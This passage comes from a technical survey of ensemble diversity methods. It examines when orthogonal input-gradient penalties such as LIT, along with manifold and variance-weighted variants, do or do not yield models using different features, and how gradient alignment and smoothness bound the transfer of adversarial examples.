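All the "best model" figures come from oracle selection, which means reporting the model that scored best on the test data. This isn't possible in practice because it requires the test labels. Teney and colleagues defend it by arguing that their contribution is the collection. Oracle selection gives an upper limit on what any selection procedure could achieve. Teney and colleagues also used it for their random-restart baseline, so the comparison between the two is fair in that respect.

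They also argue that researchers who publish other methods rely on the same advantage without admitting it. Methods that don't improve test accuracy rarely get published, and researchers probably look at test scores during development. Teney and colleagues cite a review by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that none of the methods it tested for visual styles kept its benefits without heavy tuning and early stopping based on OOD performance. The review also recommends that methods for datasets like PACS include a selection strategy. Teney and colleagues reject this recommendation because training and selection can be separate steps.

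Their best evidence that the chosen models are better is a transfer test. They took the models that had scored highest on PACS paintings and used them, without further training, to detect horses and people in VLCS, another image dataset. The AUC was 74.6 for the best random restart and 79.7 for the best model from the penalized collection. The other penalties they tried reached between 73.5 and 76.3. If oracle selection had only found models that scored well on the paintings by chance, this advantage should have disappeared. However, the test is small, covering only two categories, and they report no variation between runs. VLCS also consists of photographs, which were among the training styles.

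The oracle score is an upper limit, so it is a poor guide to what a user would get. Teney and colleagues' training curves for PACS show that the penalty produces both better and worse models than ordinary training. A wider spread raises the oracle score, but a user who chooses badly also ends up with a worse model.

A further objection is that the test data affected more than the final choice of model. For BAR, Teney and colleagues set λ by accuracy on the OOD test set, reporting that they found no other reliable way to set it. They tuned the rival penalties the same way, but random restarts have no λ to tune. For PACS, they used test accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning the extractor. They also did much of their development on the paintings, because other methods' results suggested that improvements would be clearest there, and the transfer test started from models chosen on the same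 paintings. These choices weaken the claim that their approach needs OOD information only when selecting a model. Training a collection for each value of λ and choosing from all of them could preserve the claim, but the selection step would then have several times as many candidates.

### What a real selection step needs

The selection step needs fewer labelled OOD images when the models differ more in accuracy. On the house-number collages, one model scores about 85% and another 50%. Twenty labelled collages would usually be enough to choose between them, because the better model would get about 17 right and the other about 10.

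Choosing one model is much harder on BAR, where the best penalized model is 2.7 points more accurate than the average one. If the two models differ in whether they are right on 20% of the photographs, it takes about 1,100 labelled photographs for the gap to exceed twice its standard error, and picking one model out of 64 would take more. With fewer labels, a worse model can easily score higher than the best one by chance. Averaging all 64 classifiers gives 66.1% accuracy without any selection, only a point below the oracle, so averaging would probably be the safer choice on BAR.

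Only some of the images need labels. In the BAR example, only about 220 of the 1,100 photographs help decide between the two models, because the models do equally well on the rest. Lee and colleagues therefore collect unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used, find the ones on which the candidates' predictions differ most, and label only those. They normally use 16 labels to choose between two candidates, but one was enough on the digit-and-photograph images.

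An expert can sometimes choose a model without any labels from the new setting, by checking which parts of an image each one uses. On the collages, maps of the input gradients show which of the four parts each model uses. Lee and colleagues similarly used a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, and on one training image it clearly showed that one candidate used the digit and the other the photograph. This works when the features occupy different places, but it would be harder to tell from such a map whether a model responds to a bird's shape or its color.

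There may also be no single right model to choose. Teney and colleagues point out that with too few models, each may mix the shortcut with the intended feature, and with too many, several may each learn part of the intended solution. They derive no rule for choosing the number of models.

If unlabelled images from the new setting are available, training can also use them, by rewarding disagreement on them instead of penalizing gradients. Lee and colleagues train a network with several output layers, each of which fits the labelled data, and penalize the mutual information between the layers' predictions on the unlabelled images. Pagliardini and colleagues train one model normally, then a second that fits the same labels but has a penalty of −log(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂) on each unlabelled image, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities for the same class. If both probabilities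 are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71, and if the second is 0.1, it is 0.20. Unlike NCL, these methods don't force any model to make errors on the training photographs. With only two models, Lee and colleagues reached 82.4% on the worst-performing combination after training on the photographs with waterbirds only on water, against 34.8% for restarts. But the unlabelled images must show the features in new combinations. On the digit-and-photograph images, Pagliardini and colleagues raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. They warn that a badly chosen set can create a new shortcut, because the second model may learn to recognize the unlabelled images and disagree only on those, while still using the old feature everywhere else.

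## When orthogonal gradients do and do not mean different features

LIT and the penalties derived from it measure the angle between two members' input gradients, but users want to know whether the members would behave differently if a feature such as the sky stopped predicting the label. Members with orthogonal gradients can behave identically on every realistic input, and members that use unrelated features can have gradients that are far from orthogonal. This is clearest in linear models, whose input gradients are their weights.

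### One feature recorded twice

Suppose two pixels *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie in the sky and always have the same blueness *z*. One member outputs *x*₁ and the other outputs *x*₂. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so LIT's penalty is zero, but both members output *z* for every photograph.

Real pixels are only approximate copies of one another. If each pixel equals *z* plus independent noise with a tenth of *z*'s standard deviation, the two outputs still have a correlation of 0.99. Similarly, the two kidney scores in the intensive-care example have orthogonal weights but rank patients almost identically.

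Training can also create the copies. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues warn against applying the penalty while fine-tuning a feature extractor that all members share. The extractor could copy the same feature into several channels, and each classifier could then use a different channel. This may be why Lee and colleagues' sixteen classifiers, trained from scratch along with their shared layers, all used only the digit. A frozen extractor can't add copies, although it may already contain some.

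### Independent features whose gradients overlap

The opposite error occurs when two features affect the same inputs. Suppose the blueness of a scene, *z*₁, and the brightness of the light, *z*₂, vary independently. A camera records *x*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂, and a light meter records *x*₂ = *z*₂. A member that uses only blueness has to subtract the brightness, so it computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and has the gradient (1, −1). A member that uses only brightness computes *x*₂ and has the gradient (0, 1). The dot product is −1 and the lengths are √2 and 1, so the squared cosine is 0.5, even though the two outputs are independent.

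The penalty therefore pushes the second member away from brightness. Only multiples of (1, 1) are orthogonal to (1, −1), and a member with gradient (1, 1) computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂, so it uses blueness again. If both features have variance 1, the squared correlation between the two members' outputs rises from 0 to 0.2 as the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.

The same reasoning works for any number of linearly mixed features. If *x* = *Az*, where *A* is an invertible matrix, then column *j* of *A* is the change in the inputs when feature *j* increases by one unit. A member that recovers feature *i* has row *i* of *A*⁻¹ as its gradient. The dot products between these rows are the entries of (*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero exactly when the columns of *A* are orthogonal. So members that each use a different feature have orthogonal gradients only if the features change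 the inputs in perpendicular directions. A digit and a photograph stacked in one image meet this condition because they occupy different pixels, but the color and shape of a digit may not, because both affect the same pixels.

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, show that this also happens with nonlinear mixing. They call two hidden variables orthogonal if the variables are independent given the label and together determine the input through a smooth, reversible map. In their counterexample, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal chance. *Z*₁ is a list of *k* numbers with means *y*μ₁, and *Z*₂ is a shorter list of *m* numbers with means *y*μ₂. All the numbers have variance 1 and are independent given the label. The input has two blocks:

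*x*ₐ = *g*(*Z*₁ − *Z*₂) and *x*_b = *Z*₂

where *g* is any smooth reversible function, and zeros pad *Z*₂ to the length of *Z*₁.

The best classifier that uses only *Z*₁ must undo the mixing by computing *Z*₁ = *g*⁻¹(*x*ₐ) + *x*_b, so its gradient with respect to *x*_b is proportional to the first *m* entries of μ₁. The best classifier that uses only *Z*₂ depends only on *x*_b, and its gradient there is proportional to μ₂. The dot product of the two gradients is therefore a positive number times the dot product of those two lists of means. This gives Proposition 6 of Xu and colleagues, that the expected dot product of the gradients is zero if and only if the first *m* entries of μ₁ are orthogonal to μ₂. With μ₁ = (1, 1, 1), the gradients are orthogonal if μ₂ is (1, −1) but not if it is (1, 1), although *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are independent given the label in both cases.

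Xu and colleagues then ask which second classifier the LIT loss favors when the first is fixed. They take *k* = 3, *m* = 2, μ₁ = (1, 1, 1) and μ₂ = (1, 1), and choose a particular linear *g*. The table gives each gradient up to a positive factor, based on the derivatives in their example.

| Classifier | What it uses | Gradient | Squared cosine with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All of *Z*₁ | (2, 5, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
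| Independent | All of *Z*₂ | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.0625 |
| Repeat | Two of the three numbers in *Z*₁ | (−1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |

The independent and repeat classifiers are equally accurate, so for any positive λ the loss is lower for the repeat classifier, which reuses part of the first classifier's evidence. The general condition in their Proposition 7 is too loose to guarantee this. Doubling the derivatives of *g*⁻¹ still satisfies the condition, but the independent classifier then has the lower penalty, 0.016 compared with 0.049 for the repeat. One valid example still shows that the loss can be lower for the wrong classifier, though LIT trains both members at once and might end up with a different pair.

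### Directions in which photographs never vary

Two random directions in a space with *D* dimensions are nearly orthogonal when *D* is large. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them, the squared cosine of the angle between the directions is the square of the second direction's entry on that axis. The squares of all *D* entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so the expected squared cosine is 1/*D*. This is about 0.0003 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and about 0.000007 for a color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

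Members can satisfy the penalty by changing their gradients only in off-manifold directions, which leaves their outputs on real images the same. Suppose *x*₁ measures blueness and *x*₂ is a pixel that is black in every photograph. The members *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ have orthogonal gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), but both output the blueness of every photograph. *M* members need only *M* − 1 such directions, so 64 members that all detect blueness can have mutually orthogonal gradients if photographs leave 63 directions unused. Even without careful arrangement, if each member adds a random off-manifold component three times as long as the gradient they share, the squared cosine between two members' gradients falls to about 0.01.

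Adding weight on a black pixel is probably an easier way to satisfy the penalty than finding a new feature, because it doesn't affect the cross-entropy. Switching from sky to shape means learning something harder and usually lowers accuracy during training.

Ross and colleagues recognized that their derivation of LIT assumes every small change to an input produces another realistic input, which they say does not hold for images. In the appendix to their 2019 paper, they placed a curved two-dimensional surface of data in a three-dimensional space. Applying LIT in the full space made the two members' decision boundaries differ only slightly on the surface. When the penalty ignored the direction that leaves the surface, the boundaries became as different as possible.

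*Predicting is not Understanding* reports a similar result on collages with four predictive parts. Averaged over the four tests, the best of 8 ordinary models scored 62.5%, and LIT's squared-cosine penalty raised this only to 63.0%. Maps of the input gradients showed that each penalized model responded to one pixel or a few isolated ones. With 1,024 models, the score reached 71.9%, so some penalized models did learn other features, but most were not useful.

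Without a penalty, random restarts on the tabular datasets of Ross and colleagues had input gradients with average squared cosines between 0.8 and 1. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, made a similar measurement on other data, including images. They trained 200 networks for each image dataset and 500 for each tabular one, changing only the random seed. They compared the networks' input gradients using the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each gradient's mean entry. As a baseline, they compared gradients at different inputs within the same network.

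| Dataset | Two networks, same input | One network, two inputs | Test inputs on which some pair of networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 6.1% |
| Colon tissue images | 0.92 | 0.00 | 3.7% |
| Seizure recordings | 0.33 | 0.30 | 6.0% |
| German Credit | 0.28 | 0.02 | 57.0% |

Restarts on images therefore don't always have nearly parallel gradients. The squared correlations are about 0.37 for clothing and 0.85 for colon tissue, although the square of an average only approximates the average of the squares. The seizure networks were about 97.5% accurate, and all pairs agreed on 94% of the recordings, but two networks' gradients for the same recording were hardly more alike than one network's gradients for two different recordings.

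Black and colleagues suggest that such networks reach similar predictions for different reasons. The networks may instead use the same features and differ mainly in directions in which the data don't vary. The gradients alone can't settle this, and nobody removed a feature to see which networks failed. A low squared cosine between two restarts is therefore poor evidence that they are diverse, and a penalty on that cosine can start out small even if the members use the same features.

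### Gradients that point to the wrong feature

In the examples so far, a linear model's gradient correctly gives its weights. For nonlinear models, the gradient at the training points can omit the feature that decides the label. Black and colleagues prove that for any binary classifier, there is another that assigns the same label to every possible input but has the gradient of an unrelated function everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary. The unrelated function can be any function that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable.

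The construction shifts the unrelated function up in the regions with a positive label and down in those with a negative one. For example, suppose a sky detector labels a photograph "bird" when its blueness *b* is above 0.5, and the unrelated function is tanh(*s*), where *s* measures birdlike shape. The new detector outputs tanh(*s*) + 2 when *b* is above 0.51, tanh(*s*) − 2 when *b* is below 0.49, and something in between in the narrow strip. Since tanh(*s*) always lies between −1 and 1, the first expression is always positive and the second always negative, so the labels match the sky detector's. The strip can be arranged to match too. At *b* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, the gradient with respect to (*b*, *s*) is (0, 1), which suggests a pure shape detector. LIT's penalty would be zero if this detector were paired with an ordinary sky detector whose gradient is (1, 0), yet both would mislabel every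 sparrow on a pavement.

Shape does affect the new detector's confidence, since the probability on the "bird" side ranges from 0.73 to 0.95 as *s* changes. The theorem keeps the labels the same and lets the scores vary, whereas the result of Anders and colleagues keeps the scores the same on realistic inputs and changes the gradient off the data manifold. Neither result proves that ordinary training finds such functions, but a network with a steep step between two flat regions isn't unusual. Ross and colleagues found that LIT gave inconsistent results with sigmoid and tanh units, which level off for large inputs, and worked well with ReLU and softplus units, which keep rising. They suspect that the levelling off causes the inconsistency.

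In classifiers with a separate score for each class, the gradient of a score can also change when the predictions don't. The softmax function, which converts the scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them, so adding the same quantity to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the "bird" score is 2*b* and the "other" score is −2*b*. Adding *s* − 2*b* to both gives *s* and *s* − 4*b*. The difference is still 4*b*, so the probabilities still depend only on blueness, but the gradient of the "bird" score has changed from (2, 0) to (0, 1).

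A penalty can therefore treat two models with identical predictions as orthogonal. LIT avoids this for two classes by using the log-odds, the difference between the two scores. The penalty in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* uses the gradient of the top class's score, so it has the same problem if that score is taken before the softmax. Subtracting the average score over all classes fixes this. In the example, both versions then give 2*b* for "bird".

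Teney and colleagues justify their penalty by describing input gradients as indicative of the features a model uses. That is a reasonable basis for a training signal, but showing that the trained models use different features requires a more direct test. Shah and colleagues' method of randomizing one half of an image and measuring the loss of accuracy would expose the disguised sky detector, but it requires knowing the feature and being able to change it separately.

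### Restricting the penalty to realistic changes

In an appendix, Ross and colleagues describe a way to ignore directions in which the data do not vary. At each training point, the method finds a set of tangent vectors, which point along the data manifold. It takes the dot product of each member's gradient with every tangent vector, then computes the squared cosine between the two members' lists of dot products. When two pixels copy one feature, the only tangent vector is (1, 1). The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a dot product of 1 with it, so the squared cosine is 1 and the penalty correctly treats the members as identical.

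This works less well for mixed features, because the penalty depends on which tangent vectors one uses. In the camera example, the data fill the whole plane. With the tangent vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the penalty on the blueness and brightness detectors remains 0.5. With (1, 0) and (1, 1), the directions in which the two features move the inputs, it falls to 0, as it should, but anyone who knew those directions would already know the features.

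Teney and colleagues tried to apply the independence penalty after projecting onto a learned manifold, but found it too hard to optimize for networks with hidden layers. They instead add a separate term for each model:

|proj(∇*f*) − ∇*f*|²

where proj(∇*f*) is the part of the input gradient that lies along the manifold. The term penalizes sensitivity to unrealistic changes and leaves the squared-cosine penalty as it was.

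With the copied pixels, the projection of (1, 0) onto the direction (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), so the extra term is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The term is zero if both members use the average of the two pixels, but then their gradients are parallel and the independence penalty is at its maximum. Two accurate members can't satisfy both penalties, which is the right outcome because there is only one feature. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, some models' classification loss stayed high while others converged normally. They suggest counting the models that converge as a measure of underspecification, but they have not validated this measure.

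They modeled the manifold with either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions in which the data vary most, or a variational autoencoder (VAE), which can follow curved surfaces. They estimated that the collages vary in about 24 directions and gave both models 24 dimensions. The table gives the average, over the four tests, of the best model's accuracy on each test.

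| Training method | Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 62.5 |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 8 | 63.0 |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 1,024 | 71.9 |
| Dot-product penalty | 128 | 79.2 |
| Squared cosine and manifold term (PCA) | 8 | 72.3 |
| Squared cosine and manifold term (VAE) | 8 | 76.2 |
| Squared cosine and manifold term (VAE), then fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8 |
| Ceiling (training on the test distribution) | | 85.5 |

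With the number of models held fixed, the manifold term accounts for about 13 points. Results were good with 4 to 24 models and got worse above 24, as one would expect if the data vary in about 24 directions.

Fine-tuning adds another 8.6 points. In this stage both penalties are off, and each model sees only the pixels where its gradient is larger than the other models', with the rest filled in from other images. This suits collages, where each feature has its own pixels. It would help less in separating a digit's color from its shape, since the same pixels show both.

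The collage results depend on data that the original LIT does not use. Teney and colleagues learned the manifold from the training and test images together, without labels, and the test images show the four parts in every combination. In general, they advise using unlabelled examples that include the kind of OOD data one expects.

This matters because two copies of one feature can look exactly like two features that happen to agree. Suppose sky blueness *b* and birdlike shape *s* are equal in every training photograph. The photographs then lie on the line *b* = *s*, and projecting the gradients of a sky detector and a shape detector onto that line gives the same vector, (0.5, 0.5). A penalty based on a manifold learned from these photographs would rule out an ensemble of these two detectors, which is the one we want. In practice, the shade of the sky varies among bird photographs in ways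 unrelated to shape, so training images contain some evidence that the features are separate. Unlabelled photographs of sparrows on pavements provide much more. Adding the manifold term therefore loses part of the advantage that gradient penalties have over the methods of Lee and Pagliardini, which also need unlabelled images with new combinations of features.

### Results on tissue from new hospitals

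Camelyon17 is a more realistic test, in which a model must detect tumors in tissue images from hospitals that contributed no training data. Teney and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last-layer features of a frozen DenseNet-121. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so the penalty here makes weight vectors orthogonal and needs no second derivatives. Projecting the gradients onto the manifold before comparing them also worked, although it had failed for networks with hidden layers. Each reported accuracy is that of the best model in a run, averaged over six runs.

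| Training method | Validation hospitals | Test hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 68.4 |
| Independence penalty only | 85.3 | 74.6 |
| With manifold term (VAE) | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| With manifold term (PCA) | 87.8 | 79.0 |
| With projection (VAE) | 88.2 | 76.3 |
| With projection (PCA) | 88.4 | 81.6 |
| With projection (PCA), fine-tuning and distillation | 88.4 | 82.5 |

Distillation here means training one new model on the inputs that the best models used. Since the extractor was frozen, the improvement shows that it already held useful features that its own classifier ignored. The independence penalty alone added about 6 points on the test hospitals, and including information about the manifold added another 2 to 7. The standard deviations for those versions are 1.4 to 2.9 points, so their ranking is uncertain.

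These are again oracle scores, and the penalty produced some models below the ordinary baseline as well as some above it. The best model for the validation hospitals was typically not the best for the test hospitals, so a user can't expect the best model at one new hospital to be the best at the next. A small labelled sample from the hospital where the model will be used may be enough to choose one. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on this sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set. They list an accuracy of 86.7% for NoisyStudent, a rival method, which is higher than their best result.

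The same pattern appeared on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, where each image is a list of 2,048 frozen features. The independence penalty was not enough by itself, and adding the manifold constraint improved accuracy slightly.

### Weighting directions by how much the data vary

The manifold methods sort directions into realistic and unrealistic ones. One can instead weight each direction by how much the data vary along it. For linear members, this replaces the squared cosine with

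(∇*f* · Σ∇*g*)² / ((∇*f* · Σ∇*f*) × (∇*g* · Σ∇*g*))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This is the squared correlation between the two members' outputs over the data. The table compares it with the ordinary squared cosine, with all features independent and of variance 1.

| Inputs | Gradients | Squared cosine | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = *x*₂ = *z* | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
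| *x*₁ = *z*, *x*₂ = 0 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂, *x*₂ = *z*₂ | (1, −1) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| *x*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂, *x*₂ = *z*₂ | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 0.2 |

The weighted version is correct in every row, including the mixed features that projection leaves unchanged. It also removes LIT's dependence on the units of the inputs.

The data used to compute Σ matter here too. In a training set, blueness and shape are correlated because both predict the label. If each equals the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise of variance 1, their squared correlation is 0.25, and the weighted penalty would discourage one member from using blueness while another uses shape. Computing Σ within each class removes this correlation, in line with Xu and colleagues' requirement that the features be independent given the label. If the features agree exactly in every training photograph,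 no covariance matrix computed from those photographs can separate them.

The variance-weighted version of Trinh and colleagues' FoRDE applies a related idea to deep networks. FoRDE is a particle inference method, which means it treats ensemble members as particles that each fit the data while repelling one another. The weighted version's gain over LIT on corrupted CIFAR-10 images supports the weighting, although high variance doesn't imply relevance. For example, brightness varies a lot between photographs but usually has little to do with whether they show a bird.

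### Penalties on a learned representation

Applying LIT to an autoencoder's compressed representation, as in the dSprites experiment, removes most of the unused directions before training starts. The classifier receives only a few numbers per image, so it has no always-black pixels to exploit. Compression also tends to merge copies of a feature such as blueness, since storing it twice wastes space.

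Mixed features remain a problem in the representation. If the autoencoder stores blueness plus brightness in one number and brightness in another, the camera example still applies. The dSprites ensemble member that was meant to use size had this problem.

So this remedy assumes that the representation is disentangled, meaning that each number in it controls one feature. Xu and colleagues cite an argument by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that no method can learn such a representation from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about the features. For example, if *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, then (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 are too. Both pairs contain the same information and have the same distribution, so nothing in the data favors one over the other.

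Here, LIT gives the same penalty in either representation, because a rotation preserves angles. But the penalty is also zero for two members that each use a different blend. Training can rule out such a pair only if one blend predicts the labels poorly.

### Removing one classifier's contribution from another

Xu and colleagues propose a method that compares predictions instead of gradients. It starts with a "principal" classifier that uses only the first feature and a "full" classifier trained normally on all the information. For each class, the method divides the full classifier's probability by the principal classifier's, multiplies by the class's overall frequency, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the features are independent given the label, the result is the best classifier that uses only the remaining feature.

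Suppose both classes are equally common, and for one photograph the full classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 while the sky classifier gives it 0.75. The odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. Dividing the first by the second leaves odds of 3 to 1, so the rest of the photograph gives "bird" a probability of 0.75.

Xu and colleagues tested this on fairness, where the feature to remove is known. On a German credit dataset, they removed the contribution of age from an existing classifier without retraining it. Their measure of the gap in error rates between age groups fell from 0.33 to 0.18, and accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.4%. On a census dataset with gender as the sensitive attribute, the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.12 and accuracy from 84.5% to 81.6%.

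The method needs the full classifier to use both features, which simplicity bias can prevent. On the digit-and-photograph images, an ordinary network would use only the digit, so dividing its predictions by a digit classifier's would give a probability of 0.5 for every image and omit the photograph's contribution. The digit also predicts the label almost perfectly there, so the division would involve probabilities close to zero, whereas the proof assumes that every input could occur in either class. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the simplicity bias problem and suggest training the full classifier with the gradient penalties of Ross and colleagues or Teney and colleagues, so their method may still depend on a gradient penalty to find the second feature.

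## Gradient diversity and adversarial examples that transfer between models

Randomizing a feature shows whether a model relies on it, but only if someone already knows the feature. Adversarial examples can be used to test whether two ensemble members behave differently without this knowledge. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. To make one, an attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats, keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, ε = 0.03 is about eight of the usual 256 brightness levels.

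An image altered to fool one model often fools models the attacker never used, which is known as transfer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute it to brittle features, patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the input can reverse. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same brittle features, so the same change fools them. Hwang, Chun and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use transfer to measure how similar two architectures are.

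*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) supports this reading with an experiment on two classifiers of handwritten digits, one linear and one quadratic. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The experiment then added a small pattern to the images. The product of the pattern's parts predicted the label perfectly, but the linear model could not use it because it cannot multiply inputs together. Small changes to an image could still fool either model, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

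Low transfer of adversarial examples between ensemble members is weaker evidence that they don't rely on the same shortcut. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained with different objectives, such as predicting labels and reconstructing hidden parts of images. Two networks could use different brittle pixel patterns and still both rely on a shortcut such as the sky in an image.

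### The gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to reduce transfer with a penalty much like LIT's. It uses the gradient of each member's loss instead of its output, because an attacker tries to raise the loss. If a classifier gives class *k* the score *z*ₖ and the probability *p*ₖ, and the correct class is *y*, the gradient of its cross-entropy is

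Σ *p*ₖ (∇*z*ₖ − ∇*z*ᵧ), summed over the wrong classes *k*

With two classes, the loss gradient is a multiple of the log-odds gradient, with the same sign for every member, so the cosine is the same as in LIT. With more classes, the loss gradient points mainly towards the most plausible wrong answer. It depends only on differences between scores, so it also avoids the problem with a penalty based on the top class's raw score.

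For each training example, the gradient alignment loss (GAL) combines the cosines of all pairs of members:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇ℓᵢ, ∇ℓⱼ))

This is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine of any pair, but a loose one because cosines lie between −1 and 1. If one of the ten pairs in a five-member ensemble has a cosine of 0.9 and the rest have 0, the penalty pushes the aligned pair apart about 2.5 times as strongly as each of the others. This ratio cannot exceed 7.4.

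Unlike LIT, GAL keeps the sign of the cosine, so it continues to push two gradients apart after they become orthogonal. This might help against attackers. For example, suppose two linear members have loss gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each changes its answer once its loss has risen by 1. A step of length 1 along either gradient changes only that member's answer, but the step (1, 1), of length 1.41, changes both. If the gradients pointed in opposite directions, no step would raise both losses.

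Kariyappa and Qureshi used Leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative inputs, because ordinary ReLU units leave many zeros in the gradients and so weaken the penalty's training signal. They also trained on noisy copies of the images so that the penalty applied in a region around each image.

Each tested ensemble had five networks, and the attacker knew their architecture and training data but not their weights. The attacker trained a separate ensemble of the same kind, made adversarial examples for it, and used them against the tested ensemble. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10 under the most successful of five attacks.

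| Training method | Unaltered images | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| GAL | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

GAL greatly improved protection at ε = 0.03 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about five points. Ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made for another network to the training data, protected better and lowered accuracy by only one point. Combining the methods gave the best protection. The adversarial examples in these tests came from models outside the ensemble, so the results don't show directly whether its members had stopped sharing weaknesses.

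### How far a right angle reaches

The first-order argument for a gradient penalty holds only for small steps, and how small depends on the curvature of the members' outputs. Suppose one member outputs *f* = *b* and another outputs *g* = *s* + (β/2)*b*², where *b* is blueness, *s* is birdlike shape and β sets the curvature. At *b* = 0, the gradients with respect to (*b*, *s*) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they are orthogonal. A step of length *r* along the gradient of *f* raises *f* by *r* and *g* by β*r*²/2.

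With β = 0.1, a step of length 1 raises *f* by 1 and *g* by only 0.05. With β = 20, a step of length *r* = 0.1 raises *f* and *g* equally, and the squared cosine similarity of their gradients rises from 0 at the starting point to 0.8. LIT's penalty at the starting point is zero for both values of β.

More generally, suppose a function's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. If the gradient is orthogonal to a step of length *r*, the function changes by at most β*r*²/2. The change is therefore guaranteed to stay within a tolerance τ for steps no longer than √(2τ/β), and a hundredfold increase in the curvature bound β makes this maximum length ten times shorter.

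Feature diversity concerns how members treat images that differ greatly from the training photographs in most of their pixels, such as a photograph of a sparrow on a pavement. Unless the members are nearly linear, orthogonal gradients at the training photographs are a poor guide to whether they will treat the sparrow differently. The same limit applies to Teney and colleagues' argument that members with different gradients diverge as inputs move away from the training data, because it uses the same linear approximation.

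Two models can also have orthogonal input gradients and nearly identical decision boundaries if those boundaries bend sharply. For example, the boundaries could be two staircases that climb the same diagonal, with one going up wherever the other goes across. They are at right angles almost everywhere, but if the steps are small, they separate the inputs in almost the same way.

### Smoothness as a second condition

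Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, turned this into bounds on transfer. They call a model β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. For an attack of length ε that aims at a particular wrong label, the probability that both models classify the original input correctly and both give the wrong label after the attack is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − βε²)

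provided the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, ℓ is the smallest loss that either gives the attacker's label on any input, *B* is the greatest length of their loss gradients, and *S* is the highest cosine between those gradients at any input.

The square root is the fraction of a full step's effect that an attacker gets on each model by stepping midway between the two models' gradients. It is 1 for parallel gradients and 0.71 for orthogonal ones. Making the gradients orthogonal therefore lowers the bracket only from 2 to 1.71, which has the same effect as shortening the gradients by 15%. With ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.05, ℓ = 5 and ε = *B* = 1, orthogonality lowers the bound from 3.3% to 3.0% at β = 0 and from 10% to 7.7% at β = 2. Orthogonal but curved models (7.7%) have a worse bound than parallel linear ones (3.3%).

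Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers, roughly *C* − *k*√(1 − *S*). Here *S* is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. Smoother models have a higher *C* and a lower *k*, so if two accurate models are smooth and their gradients are nearly parallel, an attack that works on one must often work on the other. If the models curve sharply, the cosine guarantees little about whether attacks transfer.

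The bounds are useful for showing which properties matter, but neither is a practical guarantee. *S* refers to every possible input, whereas training controls the cosine only at or near the training examples. As defined, ℓ also covers inputs that truly belong to the attacker's class, where it would be close to zero.

### Removing each term

The training method that follows from this, Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS), adds two penalties for each pair of members:

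λₐ |cos(∇ℓᵢ, ∇ℓⱼ)| + λ_b × max (|∇ℓᵢ| + |∇ℓⱼ|)

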